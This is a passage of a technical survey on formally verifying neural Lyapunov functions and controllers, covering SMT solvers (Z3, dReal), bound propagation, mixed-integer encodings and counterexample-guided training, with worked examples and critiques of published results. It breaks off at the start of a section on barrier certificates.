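All these formulas are polynomial, and Z3, a widely used SMT solver, decides polynomial formulas in exact arithmetic. Its answers therefore don't need the rounding and projection that turn a semidefinite solver's output into a proof. Exact solving is slower, though. Liu and Fitzsimmons found that a complete SMT procedure can be slow when it also has to choose more than three unknown coefficients of V.

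Z3 can check some networks, such as those in which every neuron squares its input. Such a network is a polynomial, and so is its Lie derivative when f is polynomial. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* notes that Z3 does not support functions beyond polynomials, which rules out tanh, exponentials and sines. No exact solver could handle every formula with a sine. Since sin x is zero exactly at the integer multiples of π, such formulas can express equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm decides those in general.

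### dReal and δ-completeness

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoided this limit by allowing a small error in one direction only. The user picks δ > 0, and the solver returns either "unsatisfiable", which means that the original formula has no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that a loosened formula has one. Loosening replaces x = 0 with |x| ≤ δ and L_f V ≥ 0 with L_f V ≥ −δ. On a bounded domain, an algorithm can always return a correct answer of this kind, even for formulas with sines and exponentials. The problem is still NP-complete, so some instances will probably always take very long.

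The solver dReal works this way, using a method called branch and prune. It starts with one box that contains the whole domain and computes the range of each expression by interval arithmetic, which combines the ranges of the parts. Suppose the constraint is x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. When y is between 2 and 4, x − y² lies between −15 and −2 and cannot be zero, so the solver trims the range of y to between 0 and 2. If trimming leaves nothing, the solver discards the box. If trimming makes no progress, the solver cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each half. If a box remains when all its sides are shorter than a preset length, the solver stops and returns "δ-satisfiable".

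An answer of "unsatisfiable" is exact because trimming never removes a solution. The computed range must contain every value the expression takes on the box, so rounding errors can only widen the range and make the solver discard less. If a solution existed, some box containing it would remain at the end.

A surviving box shows only that states in it satisfy the loosened formula, because the preset length is small enough that each expression changes by less than δ across the box. The original formula may still have no solution. For instance, x² + 0.0005 = 0 has no solution, but with δ = 0.001 the state x = 0 satisfies the loosened version. In such cases "unsatisfiable" and "δ-satisfiable" are both correct, and Gao and colleagues let the solver return either. A checker built on dReal is therefore sound but not complete. It accepts V only when dReal returns "unsatisfiable", and a "δ-satisfiable"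 answer doesn't settle whether V is valid.

Gao and colleagues argue that a "δ-satisfiable" answer is still useful, because a system is hardly safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This reasoning suits barrier certificates, whose inequalities can hold with some margin everywhere, but not Lyapunov functions, because their rate of decrease must shrink to zero at the equilibrium.

### Why the origin defeats interval arithmetic

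Take ẋ = −sin x with V = x², whose Lie derivative is −2x·sin x. On the interval [1, 2], sin x lies between 0.84 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the Lie derivative between −4 and −1.68. The upper bound is negative, so one box proves the decrease on the whole interval. (The true minimum is about −3.64. Interval arithmetic combines x = 2 with sin x = 1, although the two never occur together.)

On [0, 0.1], the same calculation gives a range from −0.02 to 0, and an upper bound of 0 does not exclude a violation. Halving the interval rules out a violation on [0.05, 0.1], where the upper bound is about −0.005, but on [0, 0.05] the upper bound is still 0. However finely the solver divides the interval, one subinterval always contains the origin, where the Lie derivative is exactly zero.

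The condition x ≠ 0 does not stop dReal from returning apparent counterexamples near the origin. With δ = 0.001, every nonzero x within about 0.022 of the origin satisfies −2x·sin x ≥ −δ, so the solver can return any of these states. A smaller δ brings them closer to the origin but does not eliminate them. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) warns that neural network verifiers can run into the same degenerate cases.

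### Leaving out a neighbourhood

The usual workaround is to check only the states outside a small ball around the origin. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) used dReal to check tanh networks and excluded the ball by adding the condition ‖x‖² ≥ ε to the formula. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration* (2024) calls this exclusion necessary for tools like dReal because the inequality becomes an equation at the origin.

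Suppose the check of ẋ = −sin x leaves out |x| < 0.1. On [0.1, 2], interval arithmetic bounds V̇ above by about −0.02, so a single box is enough, and by symmetry the same holds on [−2, −0.1]. V is initially at most 4 and falls at a rate of at least about 0.02 outside the excluded region, so every trajectory that starts between −2 and 2 reaches |x| ≤ 0.1 within about 200 time units. It then stays there, because leaving would require V to rise.

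In more dimensions, the ball and the level curves of V usually have different shapes, so trajectories can enter the ball and leave it again. They provably stay in the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the ball. For V = x₁² + 100x₂² and a ball of radius 0.01, this set is V ≤ 0.01, which extends to x₁ = ±0.1, ten times the radius of the ball.

If the check leaves out a neighborhood of the equilibrium, the proof does not establish convergence to the equilibrium, or even its stability. Consider ẋ = 0.01x − x³ with V = x², whose Lie derivative is 0.02x² − 2x⁴. If the check leaves out |x| < 0.2, the Lie derivative is at most −0.0024 on the rest of the domain, and a solver with a small enough δ accepts V. But the origin is unstable, and every trajectory that starts elsewhere converges to 0.1 or −0.1.

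Chang and colleagues defend the exclusion on the grounds that disturbances inside the ball are physically insignificant and that regions of attraction outside it are unaffected. The first point is reasonable for a drone whose sensors cannot resolve such distances. The second depends on their definition of a region of attraction, which formally requires only that trajectories never leave it. An accepted candidate does support that claim if the region is a sublevel set that contains the ball. It does not support their description of the controlled system as "provably stable" in the usual sense. ("What an accepted certificate proves" gives the measured cost of such exclusions in published certificates.)

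Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, define stability for a small set instead of a point, which better fits a check that excludes a neighbourhood of the origin. They also prove that if the origin is asymptotically stable, some neural network satisfies the Lyapunov conditions everywhere outside an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of it. Because f is unknown, the solver checks V against a learned model of f and requires the Lie derivative to stay below −β. The margin β covers the model's error, which they bound using the training error, the spacing of the samples and limits on how fast f and the model can change. The Lie derivative is continuous and tends to zero at the origin, so no V can meet this requirement close to it. Using an approximate model of f therefore makes the exclusion unavoidable for this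 check.

### Closing the gap by linearisation

When f is known, a separate argument can often cover the excluded ball. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, describe a tool that does this. It writes the system as ẋ = Ax + g(x), where the matrix A contains the derivatives of f at the origin and g is the nonlinear remainder. If ẋ = Ax is asymptotically stable, solving AᵀP + PA = −Q gives a quadratic function V_P = xᵀPx for the nonlinear system, with

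L_f V_P = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

The first term is at most −λ‖x‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q, so it is enough to show that 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖² for some r < λ. Both sides are zero at the origin, so dReal would still return a false counterexample.

The mean value theorem removes the problem. Let Dg be the matrix of derivatives of g. Since g(0) = 0, the left side is at most 2‖P·Dg‖·‖x‖², with ‖P·Dg‖ taken at its largest on the line segment from the origin to x. The factor ‖x‖² now appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

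2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r.

LyZNet checks this on a sublevel set of V_P, which is an ellipsoid and so contains every such segment. At the origin, Dg is zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ r, which holds strictly, so dReal can prove it on a small enough ellipsoid.

The system ẋ = −sin x has A = −1 and g(x) = x − sin x. Choosing P = 1 gives Q = 2 and V_P = x², and the condition becomes 2(1 − cos x) ≤ r. With r = 1.9, interval arithmetic proves the condition on [−1.5, 1.5] in one box, because the left side is at most 1.86 there. The Lie derivative is therefore at most −0.1x² on the whole interval, including near the origin. Together with the earlier box [1, 2] and its mirror image, this bound proves that every trajectory that starts between −2 and 2 converges to the origin.

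The neural network only has to work outside the ellipsoid. Let W be the trained network, and suppose the ellipsoid V_P ≤ c is a proven region of attraction. LyZNet picks two levels c₁ < c₂ and has dReal prove three statements:

- W falls at a rate of at least some ε > 0 wherever c₁ ≤ W ≤ c₂;
- every state with W ≤ c₁ lies in the ellipsoid;
- the set W ≤ c₂ does not touch the boundary of the domain.

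A trajectory that starts with W ≤ c₂ therefore reaches the set W ≤ c₁, enters the ellipsoid and converges. W need not be positive or decreasing near the origin, where neural networks are hardest to check.

Liu and colleagues compared the resulting regions with those from degree-six SOS Lyapunov functions. On the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system, the network's region covered 94.8 percent of the true region and the SOS region covered 94.1 percent. On a stiffer version, the figures were 85.2 and 70.9 percent. On a two-machine power system they were 82.3 and 18.5 percent, but the SOS method had to use a polynomial approximation of the sines in that system's equations. Verifying each network took 200 to 2,000 seconds on a 2020 laptop. The quadratic check alone can be much faster. For an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, dReal proved the condition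 on Dg over the entire state space, and hence global stability, within a millisecond.

The method requires the linear part of the system to be asymptotically stable. For ẋ = −x³, the matrix A is zero, so the linear equation has no suitable solution P, even though V = x² proves stability.

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* applies a similar idea to the trained network itself. The network approximately solves L_f V = −ω, where ω is a chosen positive function, with residual r(x). If |r| ≤ εω for some ε < 1, V still decreases. But r and ω both tend to zero near the origin, so this inequality is hard to check there, as the original condition was. If r and its first derivatives vanish at the origin, Taylor's theorem bounds |r| by a constant times ‖x‖², and the constant comes from the second derivatives of r. If ω is also at least a constant times ‖x‖² near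 the origin, the checker only has to compare the two constants.

### Linear bound propagation

Interval arithmetic also treats neurons as if they varied independently, although they all depend on the same state. This weakness matters more as networks grow. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the resulting bounds are often vacuous on large domains.

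A network with two neurons shows the effect. Let

N(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.1,

and suppose the obligation is N > 0 for x between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.1, so the obligation holds. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1, which gives only N ≥ −0.9.

Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. The second neuron has a minus sign, so it needs an upper line. On this interval ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, the line that joins its two end values. The first neuron needs a lower line, and α(x + 0.5) works for any α between 0 and 1. Together they give

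N(x) ≥ α(x + 0.5) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.1.

With α = 1, the right side is x/2 + 0.1, whose minimum is −0.4. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.15. Both bounds are tighter than −0.9 because the lines bound each neuron in terms of x, so the x terms from different neurons can partly offset each other.

In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of that neuron's weight, which leaves a linear expression in the layer before. Repeating this back to the input gives a linear function of the state, whose minimum over a box is easy to compute. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, and *BaB-prob* (2025) explains that the verifier can compute those ranges beforehand, by interval arithmetic or by the same linear method. Smooth functions such as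 tanh and sine also have upper and lower lines on any bounded interval.

### Branch and bound

A bound of −0.15 still does not prove that N > 0. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. If it cuts the interval at 0, the second neuron is zero throughout the left half, and α = 0 gives N ≥ 0.1 there. On the right half, both neurons pass their inputs through unchanged, so N is exactly 0.6. N is positive on both halves, which completes the proof. If either half had contained a state with N ≤ 0, the verifier could have returned that state as a counterexample.

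The verifier can also split on the sign of a neuron's input instead of cutting the box. For a neuron in a deep layer, the states on either side of such a split seldom form a box, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that plain bound propagation cannot use the added condition. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this type, uses the condition through the parameter β. Suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron of N and considers the case where it is off, so that x + 0.5 ≤ 0. The lower bound −(x + 1)/2 + 0.1 still has a minimum of −0.9 over the whole interval. Adding β(x + 0.5) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the bound in this case, so the result remains valid. With β = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the minimum rises to −0.15. The verifier optimizes α and β together. This case still needs another split, whereas splitting on the second neuron instead would have finished the proof without further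 splits, so the rule for choosing splits greatly affects the running time.

For a ReLU network, splitting on the signs of the neurons' inputs always gives an answer eventually, because the network is linear once every sign is fixed. For smooth functions, the verifier must keep splitting boxes until the bounds are tight enough. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* speeds this up with bounds on second derivatives. The gap between a function and its tangent plane grows with the square of the distance, so halving a box's width cuts this error to a quarter. Each box takes slightly longer to check, but the verifier needs far fewer of them.

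### Bounding the Lie derivative

The Lie derivative multiplies the gradient of the network by f, and the gradient is itself a product with one factor per layer. Ordinary linear bound propagation does not cover such products. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend it with an inequality due to McCormick. If u ≥ a and v ≥ b, then (u − a)(v − b) ≥ 0, and therefore

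uv ≥ av + bu − ab.

The right side of the inequality is linear in u and v, so the verifier can keep using linear bounds. It bounds the whole gradient by applying the inequality layer by layer, and it bounds f using a Taylor expansion with a guaranteed error bound. Earlier branch-and-bound methods for neural barriers worked only for ReLU networks, whose gradients are easier to compute. The method of Vertovec and colleagues also handles tanh and other smooth activations.

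*Hyperlyve* (2026) uses the simpler gradients of ReLU networks to include the origin in the check. Such a V is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and only f needs bounding. V must also have a corner at the origin. Consider ẋ = −sin x again, now with V = |x|. To the right of the origin, V has slope 1, so the Lie derivative is −sin x. On [0, 0.1], sin x is at least 0.998x, so the Lie derivative is at most −0.998x, which is negative except at 0. One linear bound therefore verifies the box that interval arithmetic could not. This doesn't work with V = x², because the Lie derivative −2x·sin x has slope zero at the origin. Any downward-sloping line from 0 falls below it near the origin, so it can't be an upper bound.

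### Mixed-integer programming

A ReLU network can also be translated exactly into linear inequalities plus yes-or-no variables. If the input y of a neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output w = ReLU(y) is the only number that satisfies

w ≥ 0,  w ≥ y,  w ≤ u·b,  w ≤ y − l(1 − b),

where b is 0 or 1. With b = 1 the inequalities force w = y, and with b = 0 they force w = 0. A mixed-integer solver then minimizes the network's output over all states and all values of the b's. For the two-neuron network three combinations are possible, because the second neuron cannot be on while the first is off. N is linear in each, and comparing the three minima gives the exact answer, 0.1.

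*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) used this encoding for systems that move in discrete steps from x_t to x_{t+1}. The check needs no gradients because it only requires V to fall from each step to the next. The solver maximizes the violation of each obligation over a bounded region around the equilibrium x*. A maximum of zero, reached at x*, certifies V. If the maximum is positive, the solver returns the state with the largest violation as a counterexample. In exact arithmetic, the method doesn't need to exclude a neighbourhood of x*. However, V must have a corner at x*, because a network that is linear there would become negative on one side. The paper therefore adds the term |R(x − x*)|₁ to V, where R is a trained matrix.

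The encoding works only if every part of the closed loop is piecewise linear, including the dynamics. Dai and colleagues therefore model the dynamics with a ReLU network as well, and the certificate applies to that network. Extending it to the physical system would require a bound on how far the network differs from that system.

### Using the structure of the network

dReal treats a network as one long formula of many small operations and uses interval arithmetic to bound each operation separately. This loses the dependencies between neurons, as in the bound of −0.9 above, and dReal can recover them only by splitting the state space into very small boxes. Linear bound propagation carries these dependencies from layer to layer. The mixed-integer encoding also preserves them, and it needs a binary variable only for neurons whose input can change sign.

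*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* gives another reason to prefer α,β-CROWN to general SMT and mixed-integer solvers. Propagating bounds through a layer is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many boxes at once. The verifier is therefore fast enough to treat the controller, the dynamics and V as one large computation, including its sines ("Training a neural Lyapunov function on counterexamples" describes controllers verified this way).

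In that work, the verifier must show that at each state in a box, either V decreases and the next state stays in the box, or V is at least ρ, the level that bounds the claimed region of attraction. It computes lower bounds for both alternatives on the whole box. If neither bound proves its alternative, the verifier splits the box and tries again, and it can discard any piece that lies entirely outside the claimed region without checking the decrease there. The verifier's developers also changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium, where the bounds must be tightest because the decrease tends to zero.

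## Training a neural Lyapunov function on counterexamples

When a checker rejects a candidate, it often returns a state where the candidate violates one of the proof obligations. The learner, a training program, can add that state to its data, adjust the candidate and submit it again. Most work on formally verified neural controllers uses this counterexample-guided loop.

### The Lyapunov risk

Gradient descent needs a single number that measures how badly the current candidate fails. Chang and colleagues use the Lyapunov risk, which for sampled states s₁, …, s_N is

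(1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(sᵢ)) + max(0, L_f V(sᵢ))] + V(0)².

The three terms measure negative values of V, increases of V along trajectories, and a nonzero value at the equilibrium.

Every Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so do some other functions, because a violation may lie between the samples. The risk also does not distinguish strict from non-strict inequalities, so the constant function V = 0 has zero risk on any set of samples. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* avoids this by requiring V ≥ ε and L_f V ≤ −ε at each sample, for a small margin ε. Its loss still decreases slightly when a sample exceeds the margin, so training keeps moving V away from the limit.

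Another option is to choose a form of V that satisfies some conditions whatever the weights are. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* uses

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is a network, R a trained matrix and x* the equilibrium. This V is zero at x* and positive everywhere else, so training only has to produce the decrease.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, argue for the same approach because the weights of several competing loss terms are hard to balance. Their V is ‖φ(x) − φ(x*)‖² + k·log(1 + (Σᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*))²), and they claim that the second term makes it positive away from the equilibrium. But as printed, that term is zero whenever the components of x − x* sum to zero, for example when x − x* = (1, −1). V is then positive only if φ takes different values at x and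 x*. A formal check of V > 0 would catch cases where it does not.

### One round on the damped oscillator

Suppose the learner searches for a Lyapunov function for the damped oscillator, ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂, among the functions V = a·x₁² + b·x₁x₂ + c·x₂². Their Lie derivative is

L_f V = −b·x₁² + (2a − b − 2c)·x₁x₂ + (b − 2c)·x₂².

The learner starts from the energy function, with a = c = 1 and b = 0, and has the samples (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The Lie derivative is −2 at all three, so the risk is zero. The checker then returns the counterexample (1, 0). The Lie derivative there is −b, so it is negative only if b is positive.

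Adding (1, 0) to the samples does not change the plain Lyapunov risk, because max(0, 0) is still zero. With a margin of 0.1, the state contributes max(0, 0.1 − b), and gradient descent increases b to 0.1. The new Lie derivative, −0.1x₁² − 0.1x₁x₂ − 1.9x₂², is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the checker accepts V in the second round. A learner that also adjusts a and c could reach a = 1.5, b = c = 1, which removes the cross term and gives L_f V = −x₁² − x₂².

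Too large a step would have caused a different violation. With a = c = 1 and b = 1.8, V increases at the state (1, −2). Removing this violation requires 5b < 4a + 4c, so b must be less than 1.6. The counterexamples at (1, 0) and (1, −2) together restrict b to between 0 and 1.6, and every b in that range gives a valid Lyapunov function.

Two counterexamples are enough here because each one imposes a linear inequality on a, b and c. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so a counterexample excludes an irregular set of weights. Gradient descent may also correct V at one state and make it violate the Lyapunov conditions at another.

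### Neural Lyapunov Control

Chang and colleagues credit Kapinski and colleagues (2014) and Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan with earlier, similar loops that searched among polynomials rather than neural networks. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) trained neural Lyapunov functions but validated only relaxed conditions, by sampling. Chang and colleagues combined neural candidates with a formal checker, dReal, and trained a controller at the same time.

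The candidate Lyapunov functions V are tanh networks, because the check needs the derivative of V at every state. V can start from random weights, but the controller starts as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller for a system's linear approximation near the equilibrium, because gradient descent seldom finds a good controller from a random start.

In each round, the learner lowers the risk by adjusting V and the controller together. dReal then checks the pair outside a small ball around the equilibrium. If the result is "δ-satisfiable", the learner adds the state dReal returns to its samples. This does no harm even if the state is a false counterexample.

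Chang and colleagues tested the method on four systems. They give no unit for the times, which are probably seconds.

| System | States | Learning time | Checking time | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 430 |
| Vehicle path following | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 610 |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 3,000 |
| Two-link robot balancing | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 4,000 |

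"Neural Lyapunov Control" reports regions of attraction 300 to 600 percent larger than those of the LQR controllers. An extra loss term helps enlarge them by controlling how fast the Lyapunov function V grows with distance from the origin. For the pendulum, the LQR region is an ellipse 6 units long and 0.1 wide. When V has rounder level curves, a larger sublevel set fits inside the domain.

The candidates for the ducted fan and the two-link robot lack a proof of the original conditions. dReal ran into numerical problems, so Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions after training had converged. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* also reports errors and reproducibility problems with the method beyond two dimensions.

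The comparison with sum-of-squares (SOS) methods on the pendulum is doubtful too. Chang and colleagues write that the SOS function passed dReal's complete check, yet they show trajectories that start in the SOS function's region and leave it. A trajectory cannot leave a sublevel set on which V provably decreases, so either the check covered less than that region or the simulations used a different controller.

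### Exact counterexamples

*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* keeps every function polynomial so that Z3 can check candidates exactly. This makes every counterexample a real violation, and the check does not have to exclude a ball around the origin. The networks have no bias terms, so V(0) = 0. Their last hidden layer squares its inputs and their output weights are positive, so V is never negative. Training can therefore focus on the decrease condition.

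If the learner adds only one counterexample per round, it tends to correct V at that state and fail again beside it, producing long runs of nearly identical counterexamples. The method therefore also adds 20 random states near each counterexample. On the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, which has no global polynomial Lyapunov function, a network with two hidden neurons passed the check on a disc of radius 100 after two counterexamples.

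In a comparison with three alternatives on four polynomial systems, the method also reached a radius of at least 100 on every system, while Neural Lyapunov Control and a method with fixed polynomial templates succeeded only at radius 1. SOSTOOLS, the third alternative, did better on the system above, reaching radius 800 in about 7 seconds, while the networks reached 500 in 12 seconds. On two of the other systems, however, Z3 timed out on the functions SOSTOOLS returned.

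These comparisons cover only states whose coordinates are all non-negative. One of the systems contains the equation ż = −z − 1.5y, so its trajectories leave that region through the face z = 0. For that system, checking the inequalities only on non-negative states does not by itself prove convergence.

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, from the same Oxford group, later released *Fossil 2.0* (2024), a software tool built around this loop. It uses neural networks as templates and checks the result with an SMT solver. It also produces barrier certificates and controllers, and it handles both discrete-time systems and differential equations.

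### The worst counterexample

Dai and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver that returns the state with the largest violation and other violating states it finds during the search. They used the solver to train a neural controller together with a neural V, and believe they were the first to do so with a formal proof. They compared two ways of using the solver's results.

The first method adds the counterexamples to the training data, as before. The second stores no data and uses the largest violation as the loss. To differentiate this loss, the learner fixes the solver's binary variables at their optimal values and keeps only the inequalities that hold with equality. This leaves a system of linear equations, from which the learner can compute how the largest violation changes with each weight.

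On small regions around the equilibrium, the method using stored counterexamples was faster for a pendulum with two states, taking 8.4 seconds against 224 for the other method. For a planar quadrotor with six states, the two methods took about the same time, 948 and 1,005 seconds. For a full quadrotor with twelve states, the method using stored counterexamples had not converged after five days, whereas the other method took 66 hours on average.

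Dai and colleagues suspect that the first method overfits, because a limited number of samples covers two dimensions well but twelve very poorly. They call the comparison inconclusive. The averages for the full quadrotor come from only three runs, and the first method's planar average omits two runs that timed out after six hours.

In simulation, the planar controller, trained on a larger region for a day, brought the drone to a hover from 9,996 of 10,000 starting states. The LQR controller, which does not account for the limits on thrust, succeeded from 8,078. The twelve-state result is weaker because the network that replaces the dynamics in the proof approximated them comparatively poorly. When Dai and colleagues simulated the original equations of motion instead, V sometimes increased, although the drone still reached its target.

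### Gradient attacks during training

A formal search in every round takes a lot of computation, and training does not need one. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* instead uses projected gradient descent, a technique best known for finding images that a network misclassifies. The search starts with a large batch of random states in the box, moves each state a short step in the direction that increases the violation fastest, returns any state that has left the box to the nearest point in it, and repeats. This requires only gradients, so a graphics processor can handle the whole batch at once.

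The systems in that work move in discrete steps from a state x to the next state x′. For a claimed region V < ρ, the violation at x is

min( max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + c₀H(x′), ρ − V(x) ),

where H(x′) measures how far x′ lies outside the box, κ is the fraction by which V must fall at each step, and c₀ is a positive weight. The violation is positive only if x is inside the claimed region and either V falls too little or the next state leaves the box.

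Training therefore ignores states outside the claimed region, which was essential for the planar quadrotor. When training instead required V to decrease throughout the box, the gradient search could always find counterexamples, because the box contained states that V could not certify.

Two other loss terms prepare the candidate for the final check. One lowers V at selected states that the region should cover, which keeps it from shrinking to almost nothing. The other penalizes large weights so that the functions don't change too quickly, which makes them easier to bound.

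Inside the claimed region, the violation above is exactly zero, with zero slope, wherever the conditions hold. A starting state there does not move, so the search can miss a small violating area if no starting state lands in it. Such a miss does little harm during training, but the candidate still needs a formal check before it is accepted. α,β-CROWN runs this check after training, and repeating it at different values of ρ finds the largest region that α,β-CROWN can verify.

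This division of labour made it possible to verify controllers that do not measure the whole state. One stabilizes a pendulum from its angle alone, and another keeps a planar quadrotor at constant height using six lidar distances. A second network, the observer, estimates the missing information. The certificate must cover the estimation errors as well as the true state, which doubles the number of dimensions to four for the pendulum and eight for the quadrotor.

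The networks are small. Each quadrotor controller has two layers of eight neurons. V is only a quadratic function with a trained matrix in both quadrotor examples and in the pendulum result listed below. The hardest systems therefore have a neural controller but not a neural Lyapunov function.

The same work also corrected an error in Wu and colleagues (2023), which had reported a verified controller for a six-state aircraft. The check was meant to exclude only states whose coordinates are all smaller than 0.1 in magnitude, but the code excluded every state with at least one such coordinate, which removes about 47 percent of the box from −1 to 1 in six dimensions. A formal solver cannot detect this kind of mistake because it checks only the formula it is given. With the error fixed, Wu and colleagues' training no longer succeeded on this system.

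*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) focuses on how to choose the training region. The method uses Zubov's characterization of the largest region of attraction to choose training states, and expands the training domain step by step. As in the work above, gradient search finds the counterexamples and α,β-CROWN does the proof.

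### Training on boxes instead of states

A candidate can satisfy every obligation and still be very hard to verify. The two-neuron network N from the previous section has a minimum of 0.1, but its first lower bounds were all negative. Training on counterexamples can't improve such a candidate, because it has none. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the bounds as the loss.

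The learner first divides the region of interest into boxes, 46,336 of them for the planar quadrotor. Linear bound propagation gives each box an upper bound on the violation. The learner can differentiate this bound with respect to the weights, so gradient descent can lower it wherever it is positive. After each pass through the data, the learner halves every box whose bound is still positive, cutting along the dimension that reduces the loss most. The boxes therefore become smaller and more numerous in hard areas. A second loss term still uses gradient attacks to remove obvious counterexamples early.

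For the planar quadrotor, splitting the region produced 29 million boxes, 95.6 percent of which needed no further splitting. α,β-CROWN then completed the proof, starting from these boxes instead of the whole region.

The table compares this method with the counterexample training in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. It lists how long the final check took and the volume of the verified region, which Shi and colleagues estimated by counting grid points.

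| System | Dimensions | Counterexample training: check | Region | Certified training: check | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | 6.3 | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.3 | 49 s | 54 |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Training took 1.5 hours for the planar quadrotor and 2 hours for the lidar version. In the lidar case, the final check examined 2.7 billion boxes. Without the boxes from training, the check had not finished after 12 hours. The method also succeeded on the six-state aircraft that Wu and colleagues' corrected program could not handle.

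The gains are large, but the verified regions are still small in higher dimensions. The pendulum's region fills 88 percent of its box. The lidar quadrotor's region is 164 times larger than before but fills only about 0.1 percent of its box. That box is itself small, allowing height errors of at most 10 centimetres. The percentage is low partly because of geometry, since even the largest ellipsoid that fits in an eight-dimensional box fills just 1.6 percent of it. Shi and colleagues list the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation of their work and its predecessors ("Where the method stops scaling" examines the cause).

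### When the final check is missing

*Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) extends counterexample training to systems whose parameters change over time, such as a rocket that loses mass as it burns fuel. V and the controller both depend on the state x and the current parameter θ. Niloy and colleagues used gradient attacks to train them for a pendulum and for a quadrotor with six states and three disturbance forces, but did not formally verify the results.

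Instead, they tried to falsify each trained candidate with a million states and parameter values. About 1 percent of these points violated the decrease condition by more than a tolerance of 0.001. In a second test, a million simulated trajectories from the claimed region all converged. The simulations are good evidence for the controller, although every simulation of a given system used the same parameter history. But V has known counterexamples in the claimed region, so a formal checker would reject it.

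The region that Niloy and colleagues claim consists of the states x for which V(x, θ) ≤ ρ at every possible θ. They explain that existing verifiers do not directly support this region, because a verifier would have to impose that condition while also varying θ in the decrease condition.

Requiring V to decrease at every pair (x, θ) with V(x, θ) ≤ ρ is a simpler condition that avoids the problem. This set contains more pairs than the one on which Niloy and colleagues test the decrease, but the proof needs the extra pairs because a trajectory can leave the smaller set. As V decreases along the trajectory, V(x, θ) stays below ρ for the current θ but may exceed ρ for other values of θ.

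### Why the loop may never finish

Existence theorems, such as those of Liu and of Zhou and colleagues, guarantee that suitable networks exist for large classes of systems, but not that the loop will find one. The loop can run forever even in the oscillator example. With a = c = 1, every b between 0 and 1.6 is valid. Suppose the learner starts from b = 1.8, and each time the checker returns a state where V only just fails, the learner lowers b only just enough to repair it. Then b can pass through 1.8, 1.75, 1.725 and so on, approaching 1.7 without ever becoming valid.

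Requiring a fixed margin would guarantee that the loop stops. Suppose each new candidate satisfies the obligations at all stored states by at least m, and the expressions in the obligations change by at most K per unit of distance. Then no violation can lie within a distance m/K of a stored state, so every new counterexample is at least that far from all the earlier ones. A bounded domain has room for only finitely many such states.

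The number of rounds can still be very large. If m/K is 0.1 and the box has sides of length 2, a grid of states 0.1 apart has 441 points in two dimensions and about 7 × 10¹⁵ in twelve. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' explanation of why stored counterexamples failed on the full quadrotor. Penalizing large weights helps because a smaller K lets each stored state rule out violations in a larger neighbourhood.

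The learner cannot guarantee the margin. Gradient descent may converge to weights that still violate the Lyapunov conditions at some stored states. No fixed margin can hold near the equilibrium, because V and its Lie derivative tend to zero there.

The chosen network may also be too small to represent any valid V on the domain. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, synthesis on a disc of radius 500 timed out with a two-neuron network but succeeded in 12 seconds with 50 neurons. The smaller network may have had no valid weights, or the search may have failed to find them. The program limits each run to 100 rounds, and reaching this limit leaves the system's stability undecided.

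## Neural barrier certificates for safety

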